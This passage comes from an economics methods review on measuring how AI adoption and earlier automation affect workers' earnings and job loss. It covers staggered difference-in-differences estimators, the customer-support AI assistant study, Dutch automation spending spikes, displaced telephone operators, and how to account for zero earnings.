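A stacked design does much the same thing by building a small dataset for each adoption year. The dataset for 2024 might follow workers from 2021 to 2026 at employers that adopted AI in 2024 and at employers that did not adopt it before 2027. The researcher lines the datasets up by years since adoption and runs one regression on all of them, with separate worker and year effects for each dataset.

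Another option is imputation. The researcher estimates the worker and year effects using only observations from before adoption, predicts what each worker would have earned later without AI, and subtracts the prediction from actual earnings.

| Method | Suits worker data when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Many workers share each adoption year, and the groups differ in ways recorded before adoption | Noisy for small groups; relies heavily on the year before adoption |
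| Sun and Abraham | The aim is to trace losses year by year, and many employers never adopt | Less convenient for adjusting for workers' characteristics |
| Stacked comparisons | The researcher wants to match workers separately for each event, as in displaced worker studies | The same comparison worker can appear several times; the regression may weight events oddly |
| Imputation | Records cover many years before adoption, and precision matters | Needs parallel trends over all those years |

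### How much the choice matters

The old regression is often less misleading than the example suggests. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9 percent of comparisons with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and in 12.0 percent with imputation. Much of this was noise. The sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3.9 and 2.8 percent of comparisons, respectively. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors that were on average 40 percent larger for Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and 9 percent larger for imputation.

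Old and new estimators may disagree more in worker data. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same test to two business journals and found more sign changes, 25.1 and 18.0 percent. The disagreement was concentrated in datasets that people or firms enter and leave, where the correlation between old and new estimates was about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 elsewhere. Records of workers who lose their jobs are datasets of this kind. These figures come from fewer than 30 papers, though, so a handful of unusual ones could be responsible.

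Proserpio points out that a widely used package for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method drops, by default, anyone who is missing from the data in any period. If payroll records stop when someone is laid off, this default removes displaced workers from the sample. Researchers should enter zero earnings for the missing periods or, because some of these people will have found work that the records don't cover, show how the result changes when they do.

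### When the technology changes during the study

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once in November 2022, so the date of public access does not vary between employers. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, use that month as a common starting date and compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. This avoids the problem of staggered dates, but as they acknowledge, adoption was gradual. They therefore estimate the effect of AI becoming available rather than of workers using it. If a study instead uses employers' own adoption dates, workers at employers that have not yet adopted AI may already use chatbots on their own, so the study measures what the employer's adoption adds to that use.

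Later adopters also get stronger software. An insurer that started in 2023 and one that started in 2025 bought very different products, and the earlier buyer has probably upgraded since. Suppose a study finds these effects on incumbents' earnings, in percent:

| Year of adoption | Effect in 2023 | Effect in 2024 | Effect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 2024 | | −3 | −5 |
| 2025 | | | −4 |

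Perhaps each year of use adds 1 point to workers' losses and each year's improvement in the models adds another. Or perhaps better models make no difference, each year of use adds 2 points, and losses were larger from the start at employers that waited, by 1 point for each year they waited. Both explanations fit every number in the table, but they lead to different predictions for what would happen if models stopped improving after 2025. Losses at the 2023 adopters would then grow by 1 point a year under the first explanation and by 2 points under the second.

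A larger sample cannot separate the effects of adoption year, time since adoption and calendar year, because calendar year always equals adoption year plus time since adoption. The researcher needs employers that adopted AI at the same time but upgraded at different times, for example because they used different vendors. This requires recording which model each employer was running and treating a major upgrade as a separate event.

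Averaging effects by years since adoption adds another distortion. In the table, the average effect is −3 in the first year of use, −4.5 in the second and −6 in the third, so losses seem to grow by 1.5 points a year. At every employer, they grow by 2. The average understates the growth because later adopters, which have larger losses, drop out of it. Averaging over the same employers in every year of use avoids this.

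### Adoption by degrees

Employers differ in how much they use AI as well as when they adopt it. One may buy chatbot licences for a tenth of its claims handlers, while another routes every claim through AI software. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) considers adopters that differ in both timing and intensity, and shows that the usual regression mixes comparisons across adoption dates with comparisons across levels of use. Adding a usage score for each employer to the regression therefore does not solve the problem.

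Separate estimates for light and heavy adopters, each compared with employers that have not yet adopted AI, are easier to interpret. If earnings fall by 1 percent at light adopters and 5 percent at heavy ones, both figures can be sound estimates of the effect of adoption at those employers. But the 4-point gap is the effect of heavier use only if light adopters would have had the same losses as heavy adopters if they had used AI as much. They may have used it less because it suited their work poorly. The researcher also chooses the cutoff between light and heavy use, and should check whether the results change if "heavy" means that half of the staff use the tool each week rather than a quarter.

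### Hiring freezes and disappearing comparison groups

All these methods rely on the no-anticipation condition, which an insurer violates if it cancels its trainee intake a year before the software arrives. Such anticipation can bias the measured change for both adopters and the comparison group. Suppose a hiring freeze cuts headcount by 2 percent in the year before adoption, and the total reduction reaches 5 percent in the year of adoption. Adopters then shrink by only 3 points relative to the year before. If the comparison group consists of employers that will adopt a year later, their own hiring freeze shrinks them by 2 points over the same period, so the estimated effect is −1 point instead of the true −5.

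To correct for anticipation, the researcher can move the baseline back and exclude employers that are about to adopt from the comparison group. If employers respond up to $a$ years ahead, $Y_{g-1-a}$ replaces $Y_{g-1}$ in the formula, and the comparison group becomes employers with $G > t+a$. In the example, setting $a=1$ restores the estimate of −5. Job adverts, budgets and purchase dates can help the researcher choose $a$. But some employers may stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, without planning to buy a particular product, and no adjustment to the dates can correct for this.

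Excluding these employers further shrinks a comparison group that is already getting smaller. If AI use keeps spreading as fast as the New York Fed found among service firms in its region, hardly any comparison firms will be left by 2028, and those will probably be unusual. A study should report how many employers remain in the comparison group each year and stop estimating effects when there are too few.

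Employers that never adopt AI can serve as a comparison group for longer than later adopters can, but they may resemble adopters less. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch firms that automated and firms that did not were on different employment trends, so they compared firms that automated at different times. For AI, it makes sense to report results with each comparison group. If the results differ, the researcher should find out whether the never-adopters were already on a different path or the later adopters were already cutting back.

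### What a flat trend before adoption can show

Plotting the gap between the groups before the event sometimes shows that their trends clearly weren't parallel. Chen and colleagues used a simple difference-in-differences comparison to estimate that unemployment in highly exposed occupations was 1.2 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release, but unemployment in the two groups had already been moving differently. When they reweighted the comparison occupations to match the exposed occupations' earlier path, the estimated effect was negligible.

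Failing to detect a difference in pay trends before adoption is only weak evidence that there was none. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, shows that the usual tests often miss trends large enough to matter. Suppose adopters' pay would have fallen behind the comparison group's by 0.5 points a year without AI. Two years before the baseline year, adopters' relative pay would then be 1 point higher than in the baseline year. If the standard error of that estimate is also 1 point, a 5 percent significance test detects the difference only about 17 percent of the time. Three years after the baseline, the same trend has added 1.5 points to the estimated loss, so a true loss of 2 points looks like 3.5.

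Keeping only the studies that pass a test for trends before adoption can make the bias worse. A downward trend is easiest to miss when, by chance, pay at adopting employers is measured as too high in the baseline year, because the earlier years then look level with it. The researcher also compares every later year with that baseline, so the same error makes the estimated loss larger.

Instead of treating the test as pass or fail, Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, ask how far the conclusion would change if the trends diverged by a stated amount. One version limits each year's divergence after the event to $M$ times the largest yearly divergence before it. In the example, the largest earlier divergence was 0.5 points and the estimate covers three years, so the possible bias is $3 \times 0.5 \times M$:

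| Limit on later divergence | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|
| None allowed ($M=0$) | −3.5 |
| As large as before ($M=1$) | −5.0 to −2.0 |
| Twice as large ($M=2$) | −6.5 to −0.5 |
| Three times as large ($M=3$) | −8.0 to +1.0 |

The finding that pay fell holds unless factors other than adoption later caused adopters and other firms to diverge by more than about 2.3 times as much as they ever had before adoption. Divergence that large may be plausible for AI, because interest rates, the end of pandemic-era hiring and remote work all affected adopters and other firms differently in the same years.

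If the groups were already diverging steadily, it is more natural to assume that the old trend roughly continued. Extending the fall of 0.5 points a year accounts for 1.5 of the 3.5 points, which leaves an effect of −2 points. Letting the slope change by up to 0.1 points each year adds 0.6 points of uncertainty either way, so the effect lies between −2.6 and −1.4 points. These ranges leave out sampling error, which the full method includes and which would widen them.

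### Counting employers instead of workers

When a company adopts AI, all its workers are affected together, as they are when it loses a client or hires a new chief executive. A thousand workers at one insurer therefore provide much less information than a thousand workers at different employers. The standard remedy is to cluster standard errors by employer, which allows for any correlation among colleagues.

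Clustering standard errors by employer can make them much larger. With $m$ workers per employer and a correlation of $\rho$ between colleagues' unexplained changes in earnings, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly $1+(m-1)\rho$. If a study has 20,000 workers at 200 employers and $\rho$ is 0.05, the factor is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. A standard error of 0.5 points becomes 1.2, and the study is about as informative as one with 3,400 unrelated workers. Workers who change jobs should stay in the cluster of their original employer, because that employer's decision determined which group they are in.

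Standard errors clustered by employer are unreliable when there are few employers or when one dominates. Hull left out estimates based on the equivalent of fewer than 10 clusters, or in which a single cluster had more than a quarter of the weight. An AI study with 50,000 workers could fail that test if most of them worked for two banks.

### The AI assistant in customer support

The best-known staggered rollout of generative AI took place inside one company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large US software firm. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Most of the agents who received it did so in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, so the comparison agents could not have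 been using ChatGPT on their own.

Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before they got access, and only two people ran the sessions. The firm's software budget was also limited, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. In the average team, 5 percent of active agents had access in October 2020 and 70 percent in January 2021. These constraints make comparisons based on timing more credible than if each agent had decided when to start, but managers still chose who went first. Agents who later received the assistant resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it.

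Adjusting for this selection reduced the estimate. With controls for only month and location, access raised output by 0.47 resolutions an hour. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared agents with their own earlier performance and adjusted for time in the job, the gain was 0.30, or 15 percent. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 0.53, the three middle groups each gained about 0.3, and the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing.

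They also estimated the effect with four newer methods:

| Method | Extra resolutions per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Imputation | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 |

The paper describes these results as similar. They all show that output rose, but the gain ranges from 11 to 29 percent of the earlier average, so the headline estimate of 15 percent is less certain than its confidence interval implies. The old regression would understate the gain if it kept growing after adoption, as three of the four newer estimates suggest. But the event study shows only slight growth after the first month, so the estimates may differ more because each method uses different agents and months.

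The standard error also depends on the assumed clusters. It is 0.033 when clustered by agent, 0.046 by team and 0.050 by location. Clustering by agent is defensible here because access varied within teams. The estimate is clearly different from zero in all three cases.

The study also has some evidence on changing treatment strength. The developers updated the model during the rollout, and early, middle and late adopters had similar gains in their first month of use. But those updates were spread over months and applied to one product, whereas the systems employers bought in 2023 and 2026 were several generations apart.

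None of these results measures displacement. The economists had no data on individual pay, hiring or the firm's total demand for labour. They observed agents' output only in months when the agents handled chats, so an agent who lost their job would disappear from the records. The comparison agents worked for the same operation, so if the firm had responded to the assistant by laying off a tenth of both groups, comparing the groups would not have revealed the job losses.

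Higher productivity can lead to either more or fewer jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could have handled the same number of problems with about 12 percent fewer hours. If faster service led customers to ask correspondingly more questions, the firm would have needed as many hours as before. The study's closest measure to an employment outcome is the rate at which agents left. Among agents with less than six months in the job, this rate was about 10 percentage points lower with the AI assistant, from a baseline of 25 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues advise caution about this result because managers may have given access to the agents they expected to stay.

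To study displacement using the rollout, a researcher would need to link everyone employed before it began, including those who left, to later payroll records. The researcher would also need to compare these workers with support agents at companies that had not yet bought such a tool.

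## What these designs found for earlier automation

The customer support study could not follow agents who lost their jobs. Economists have followed such workers for several older technologies, and an AI study could copy their designs. In most cases, automation made workers who already held the affected jobs worse off. Their average loss was much smaller than in a mass layoff, partly because many of them kept their jobs.

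### Spending spikes at Dutch firms

The closest template is Bessen and colleagues' study of Dutch firms between 2000 and 2016. The version published in 2025 found that automation cost incumbent workers a total of about 9 percent of one year's earnings over five years. A 2020 draft explains the method in detail and puts the loss at 10 percent.

Dutch firms report each year how much they pay outside specialists for automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The draft covers 35,567 firms, which spent an average of about €1,000 per worker a year. A firm has a spike in any year when this spending, adjusted for inflation, is at least three times its average in the other years, so a firm that averages €100,000 in other years would have to spend at least €300,000. The automation event is the firm's largest spike. About 29 percent of the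 firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one.

Firms that automated had been adding staff about 2 percentage points a year faster than firms that did not, so the economists compared their workers with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. The gap keeps the comparison firms' own automation out of the follow-up period. For a 2003 event, for example, the comparison firms automated in 2008 or later. Everyone in the sample had been with their employer for at least three years. The economists matched workers on industry, calendar year and earnings in each of the three previous years, then stacked the events.

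In the draft, incumbents earned 1 percent less than the comparison workers in the year of the event, and the loss grew by half a percentage point a year to 3 percent in the fifth year. The losses totaled about €4,000 per incumbent, and state benefits replaced only about 15 percent of that. In the fifth year, incumbents still at an automating firm had a 12.5 percent chance of leaving, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Workers with less than three years at the firm had no detectable losses, but some firms may have hired them with the new technology in mind.

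Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work, because they found little change in daily wages. The draft's figures do not fully support this. Incumbents spent about 13 extra days out of work over the five years, which is 4 percent of a calendar year or 5 percent of a working year, so this directly explains at most about half of a 10 percent loss. A fall in daily pay of around 1 percent may explain the rest, and it would be hard to distinguish from zero in any single year.

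The weakest assumption is that early and late automators would otherwise have followed the same path. The two groups' earnings moved together before the event, but matching on those earnings largely guarantees this. The results barely changed when the economists dropped firms with mergers, takeovers or restructurings, which is a better check. The losses were somewhat smaller without firms that had recently gained a new top earner, possibly a new manager, so some managers may have automated and cut staff for other reasons at the same time. The comparison firms may also have been growing unusually fast in the years before their own automation, which would make the estimated losses too large.

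The economists repeated the analysis for spikes in computer purchases and found no loss of earnings. This suggests that the design does not show harm after every large investment in technology. But most Dutch offices already had computers by 2000, so many of these purchases were probably replacements, and the result is weaker evidence of what happened when computers first arrived.

### How this differs from a mass layoff

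Automation at Dutch firms was more gradual than a mass layoff and displaced far fewer workers, as Bessen, Goos and colleagues noted in *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study. Dismissing workers on permanent contracts is expensive, and a firm may pay for a system well before it fully works. A study that stopped a year after the event would have found an annual loss of 1.5 percent, half the later loss.

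The 9 percent loss is a five-year total averaged over all incumbents, or about 2 percent a year, so it is not comparable with the 25 percent a year that displaced workers lost in Pennsylvania. If 10 percent of incumbents left because of automation and nobody else lost anything, an average loss of 3 percent in the fifth year would mean that those leavers lost 30 percent, as much as workers lose in a typical mass layoff. The small change in average daily wages could also hide large pay cuts for some workers.

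Ten percent is a realistic share. *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, which also uses Dutch spending spikes, finds that 11 percent of incumbents in domestic firms and 24 percent in multinationals left because of automation. According to the related *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, the 24 percent is the total by the fourth year, in addition to the third of workers who would have left anyway. Automation at a multinational can therefore lead to nearly as many departures as a mass layoff, but over several years. Some of the extra leavers may have moved to better jobs rather than been displaced.

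Automation's effects on incumbents can also differ from its effects on a firm's total employment. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, used spikes in Portuguese firms' imports of automation equipment and found that automation created jobs in small firms and reduced them in larger ones. In the Netherlands, incumbents had larger losses at smaller firms. Both results could hold in the same country, because a small firm can replace ten long-serving workers with fifteen new ones.

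### Telephone operators who lost their jobs

The switch to dial telephones in American cities is a much cleaner event to study than a spending spike, because it is clear which job the technology replaced. In 1920, about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. In smaller cities, the whole network usually changed over within minutes.

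Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these changeovers from company archives and local newspapers. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They looked for each operator in the census ten years later. Many of the women had married and changed their names, so the economists relied on family trees that genealogists had built online, which let them follow about 27,000 operators.

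They then compared operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and asked whether the difference between the two groups changed more in cities that switched than in those that did not. This triple comparison, like the one described earlier for AI layoffs, removes the effect of anything that affected all working women in a city equally.

| Outcome ten years later | Effect of the switch on operators |
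|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 percentage points |
| Working at all | −4 points overall, −7 points for those over 25 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | +10 points |

The effect was eight points, even though the technology eliminated most of these jobs, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year anyway. Only about a quarter would still have been operators a decade later, and the switch cut that share by about a third. Turnover is also high in customer support, so a study of AI there could find a small effect on incumbents even if AI eliminated most of the jobs.

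The study can't measure how much pay the operators lost, because the census did not record earnings until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross instead assigned each occupation the median earnings of women who held it in 1940. This method misses pay cuts within an occupation, and a census every ten years misses most spells of unemployment. A government survey from the time provides some evidence on both. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 were working a year later, including 18 who were back at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

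The comparison depends on cities that switched being similar to cities that had not, but the timing was not random. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved and local networks grew. The triple comparison helps because a growing city should offer more work to the operators' neighbours too, but it would fail if growth helped operators more than other women. Some of the timing does look arbitrary. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

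### The women who came after them

The results were different for women who reached working age after the switch. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 had held most of the operator jobs, and the number of them working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet the share of this group in work did not detectably change. Among those with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8 points.

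Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The growth in secretarial work came mainly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports this explanation. But the new jobs were not always as good. Women aged 16 to 20 moved mostly into restaurant work, and the average pay level of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

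The finding that employment did not fall also rests on an imprecise estimate. The estimated effect on the employment rate is +0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to +0.9. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 percent of all women in the group, including those not in work. A fall in employment of that size is inside the interval, so the data can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The wage estimates are even less precise and are consistent with changes of 10 percent in either direction. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the switch.

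Automation would have appeared to do lasting damage to women's employment in a study of the operators alone, but hardly any in a study of the later cohorts alone.

### When an occupation changes before the layoff

Technology can also make job loss more costly without causing it. Suppose an architect loses a job because the firm goes bankrupt. If most architecture firms now require design software that this architect never learned, finding similar work will be harder than it would have been ten years earlier.

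Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They measured technological change in each occupation by the increase between 2007 and 2017 in the share of its online job adverts that asked for computer or software skills. They then compared workers displaced in ordinary job losses from occupations that changed a lot with those displaced from occupations that changed little.

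The reasoning behind this is easiest to see in a simple model from Braxton and Taska's appendix. Say that new jobs in the old occupation pay a fraction $\gamma$ more than the lost job, because they use better technology. A share $\pi$ of displaced workers lack the skills for them and have to take other work that pays a fraction $\eta$ less. The average change in earnings is

$$(1-\pi)\gamma - \pi\eta$$

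which is a loss whenever $\pi > \gamma/(\gamma+\eta)$. If the new jobs pay 5 percent more, the other work pays 25 percent less and half of the displaced workers lack the skills, the average loss is 10 percent. The data fit this account, because the results come from workers who left the most exposed occupations.

A researcher who looked only at employment and pay by occupation would have missed these losses and concluded that the new software was harmless or even good for workers. The occupations that changed most did not shrink relative to others, and their average pay grew faster, even as people who lost their jobs found it harder to return to the same kind of work.

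The 45 percent is a causal estimate only if displaced workers from the two kinds of occupation would otherwise have had similar losses. That is doubtful, because the fast-changing occupations employed more graduates and older people and involved more mental work. Braxton and Taska therefore measured changes within each state as well. For example, the share of architecture adverts asking for software skills rose by less than 20 percentage points in some states and more than 50 in others. The state-level measures gave very similar results, which makes it less likely that fixed differences between occupations explain the whole effect.

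Blien, Dauth and Roth (2021), in *Occupational routine intensity and the costs of job loss*, applied a similar idea to mass layoffs in Germany, comparing workers displaced from more routine jobs with those displaced from less routine ones. Routine work follows set procedures that machines or conventional software can carry out. Workers from more routine jobs had larger and longer-lasting losses. But routine jobs may also differ in other ways that affect losses. If many were at factories that paid unusually well, for example, their workers had more to lose regardless of what happened to demand for routine work. Goldman Sachs has since studied the losses of workers displaced by earlier technologies in the United States.

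### Copying the designs for AI

Each of these designs has a natural AI version, but some will be much harder to carry out than others.

| Earlier design | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in automation spending | Jumps in AI spending or in recorded use | Cheap subscriptions may not show up |
| City-by-city telephone switching | One company introducing the same AI system at different sites on different dates | Staff at every site can already use chatbots |
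| Rising software requirements in job adverts | Rising demand for AI skills, by occupation and state | Employers may ask for AI skills that the job does not need |
| Routine intensity of the lost job | AI exposure of the lost job | Exposure does not show whether other employers have adopted AI |

Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees usually spends €1 million a year on automation services, which is close to the Dutch average per worker. It would need to spend €3 million in one year to have a spike. If it buys every employee a chatbot subscription at €300 a year, its spending rises only to €1.3 million. The Dutch rule would miss this adoption and might put the insurer in the comparison group. If AI spending were counted separately, even a small first subscription would count as a spike. A threshold based on how many employees use the software, and for how much of their work, would be more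 informative.

It is also unclear whether AI will affect incumbents more like automation services or more like computers. Software that settles claims without a claims handler resembles automation services, while a chatbot that helps the handler write letters is closer to computers. Pooling the two could produce a small average effect that describes neither. But technology that helps workers can still harm some of them. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to workers' records and found that labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Technologies that complemented labour raised employment in the affected occupations, but predicted losses mainly for older or highly paid workers, whose experience may have been with older methods.

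The designs are more likely to carry over to AI than the effect sizes are. Mechanical telephone switches did much the same job for decades, so their effect on the number of operators was immediate and then steady. AI systems improve every few months, so an estimate for firms that adopted AI in 2024 may be out of date before the follow-up period ends. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers now at risk are likely to, but that telephone switching directly affected a relatively small share of all jobs.

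AI may also affect different people than earlier automation did. In the Netherlands, the losses from automation were largest for older and middle-educated workers, and in the telephone industry, existing operators fared worse than the women who came after them. Some of the most worrying evidence on AI so far concerns young people who have not yet been hired. Many of the young women who might have become telephone operators found work as typists and secretaries instead. That kind of office work is among the easiest for AI to do, so young people today may have to find other kinds of work.

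## Measuring employment, earnings and wellbeing after job loss

Economists studying telephone operators had to infer the operators' pay from their occupations. Payroll records now show what most employees earn each quarter, but researchers still have to decide how to count someone who earns nothing. The records also don't cover health or happiness, which job loss can damage.

### Keeping people who earn nothing

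Suppose an insurer lays off five claims handlers who would otherwise have kept earning the same pay. A year later, two have no job and the other three have jobs that pay 10 percent less.

| | Earnings without the layoff | Earnings after the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Handler A | $30,000 | $0 |
| Handler B | $40,000 | $0 |
| Handler C | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Handler D | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Handler E | $70,000 | $63,000 |
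| Average of all five | $50,000 | $32,400 |
| Average of those with jobs | $50,000 | $54,000 |

The true average loss is 35 percent. A researcher who excludes people with zero earnings finds that the laid-off handlers earn 8 percent more than similar handlers who kept their jobs, because the average no longer includes the two lowest-paid people.

Comparing C, D and E with their own earlier pay gives a loss of 10 percent, which is correct for those three but leaves out the two people who lost the most. In real data it may be wrong even for the three, because their pay would have changed anyway, and nobody knows which of the handlers who kept their jobs would have found new ones if the insurer had laid them off. Athey and colleagues, who studied Swedish closures, therefore concentrate on earnings. Looking only at the wages of people with new jobs would make the displaced workers less similar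 to the comparison workers matched to them.

Zeros are also a problem when researchers measure earnings in logarithms, as they often do. Zero has no logarithm, so the software drops every period in which a worker earned nothing. Some researchers add 1 to everyone's earnings before taking logarithms, but the result depends on the units. A fall from $50,000 to nothing counts as a drop of 10.8 if the data are in dollars and 3.9 if they are in thousands of dollars.

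It is safer to divide each year's earnings by what the same worker earned before the event. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) does this for German plant closures, using average earnings over the three years before the closure. Losses are then measured in years of prior pay. Someone who earns nothing for five years loses about five years of prior earnings, or more if their pay would have grown.

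As in Pennsylvania, people with recorded earnings of zero can still be earning money. Hanushek and colleagues keep people who retire, become self-employed or take certain government jobs in their sample, and count their earnings as zero because the social security data no longer cover them. Suppose 12 percent of displaced workers and 4 percent of comparison workers have no recorded earnings. If all of them were earning as much as before, counting them as zeros would overstate the loss by about 8 percentage points. Tax records that include self-employment can reduce this error.

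Income falls by less than earnings when someone loses a job, because taxes fall and benefits rise. Athey and colleagues found that Sweden's tax and benefit system protected the workers with the largest losses better than other displaced workers, though this advantage shrank over time.

### Splitting the loss into parts

Once the zeros are in, the average loss has an exact breakdown. Let $e$ be the share of people with a job, $h$ the average hours that those people work in a year, and $w$ their total pay divided by their total hours. Average earnings, including zeros, are

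$$\bar Y = e \times h \times w$$

Hourly pay can be split further, because some employers pay everyone more than other employers would pay the same people. Economists call this difference the *employer pay premium* and estimate it by following many workers who move between firms. If people's pay typically rises 5 percent when they join a company and falls 5 percent when they leave, that company probably has a premium of about 5 percent.

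The table applies this to a larger group of laid-off claims handlers, with invented figures.

| Part of earnings | Without the layoff | After the layoff | Ratio | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 95% | 80% | 0.842 | 52% |
| Hours a year, if employed | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.950 | 16% |
| Employer's general pay level | 100 | 97 | 0.970 | 9% |
| Hourly pay, at the old employer's pay level | $30.00 | $27.84 | 0.928 | 23% |

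Multiplying the four ratios gives 0.72, so earnings fall by 28 percent, from $57,000 to $41,040. Each part's share of the loss is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 0.72. The last three rows cover only people with jobs, unlike the first, which covers everyone, so the five-handler problem applies to them. If the lowest-paid handlers are the ones who stay out of work, hourly pay will seem to have fallen by less than it did.

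Lachowska and colleagues could make this split because Washington State's payroll records include hours, which most states' records do not. In the version of their study published in 2020, they attribute the long-term losses mainly to hourly pay, which dropped when workers lost their jobs and recovered slowly. Lost employer premiums account for only 17 percent of the losses, and 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to employers whose premiums were at least as high as their old employer's.

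More than half of the fall in hourly pay came from losing a good match between worker and employer. A claims handler who has spent ten years learning one insurer's old policies may be worth more to that insurer than to any other employer, even one that generally pays well.

Lower-paying employers seem to matter more in Germany. Hanushek and colleagues report that moves to such firms explain a substantial part of the average loss, in line with earlier German research. The two countries may really differ, but the contrast may also reflect differences in their records. The German data do not include hours, so a move from full-time to part-time work looks like a cut in hourly pay.

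This breakdown is also useful for studying the effects of AI. If AI has made a skill less valuable everywhere, laid-off workers' hourly pay should fall even when they move to employers with the same premium. But losing a good match has the same effect. One way to separate the two is to compare claims handlers displaced in 2026 with those displaced in 2019. Both groups lost their matches, but only the later group was looking for work after generative AI had spread. The reliability of the comparison depends on how well it adjusts for everything else that changed in the job market over those seven years.

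### How unevenly the losses fall

An average can hide large losses for a few people, so Hanushek and colleagues built a separate comparison for each of about 15,500 workers whose West German employers closed between 2000 and 2005. Their method, called *synthetic control*, has four steps.

1. Find workers at surviving firms with the same sex, education, broad industry and occupation as the displaced worker.
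2. Keep the 20 whose earnings had followed the most similar path over the five years before the closure.
3. Weight those 20 people so that their average age, firm size and past earnings come as close as possible to the displaced worker's. This step leaves out the last year before the closure, in case pay had already begun to respond.
4. Subtract their weighted average earnings from the displaced worker's actual earnings in each later year.

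Over five years, the average worker lost 1.26 years of earnings, but the most common loss was 0.28 years, or a little over three months. About 23 percent of workers (3,631 people) earned more than their synthetic comparisons.

Average earnings losses can hide large differences between similar workers. When a heating and air-conditioning firm closed in 2000, it displaced 30 workers, of whom 29 had completed an apprenticeship and 20 had done the same kind of job. Three years later, they had lost an average of 38 percent of their former annual earnings. About a third had seen their earnings collapse immediately, and some of those had since recovered. Many others had no significant loss.

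Hanushek and colleagues conclude that most displaced workers recover quickly, but their results are less favorable. When they sorted workers into ten equal groups by total loss, average earnings in each of the six groups with the largest losses never returned to their earlier path. The most common loss is also a poor summary when losses form more than one cluster. Among women, a second cluster lost around four years of earnings out of five, probably because they left paid work altogether.

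Some of the spread in these estimates must be luck unrelated to the closure. A single worker may fall ill or win a promotion in any year, while an average over several comparison workers smooths such events out. Even people who never lost a job would therefore show some "gains" and "losses" against synthetic comparisons. The economists found that displaced workers' earnings differed from their comparisons' by significantly more than other workers' did. So the effects of displacement do vary between workers, but 23 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share who were better off because of it.

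Average losses differed between groups in familiar ways. Workers with the least education lost 1.9 years of earnings, compared with 0.8 for those with degrees. Women lost 1.6 years and men 1.1. Yet all the recorded information about workers before the closure, including their firm, occupation and town, explained only 17 percent of the variation in individual losses. That figure is low partly because some of the variation comes from luck, which no characteristic can predict.

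Athey and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They used a machine-learning method called a *generalized random forest*, which builds many decision trees. Each tree divides workers into groups, for example by age and then by industry, wherever the split best separates large effects of displacement from small ones. They trained the model on part of the data, used it to rank the remaining workers by predicted loss, and then measured how much workers in each tenth of the ranking actually lost. In the tenth with the largest predicted losses, earnings fell by almost 50 percent in the short run, about eight times the fall in the least affected tenth. Even within a single closure, average losses ranged from 12 to 40 percent.

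Both results can be true, because it is much easier to predict a group's average loss than one person's. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 percentage points for predicted losses and 40 for actual losses. Accurate predictions would then explain $(12/40)^2$, or 9 percent, of the variance between individuals while still separating high-risk groups from low-risk ones. A government could use such a model to decide which displaced workers to help first, but some workers in the tenth with the largest predicted losses would turn out fine, and some in the tenth with the smallest would be hit hard.

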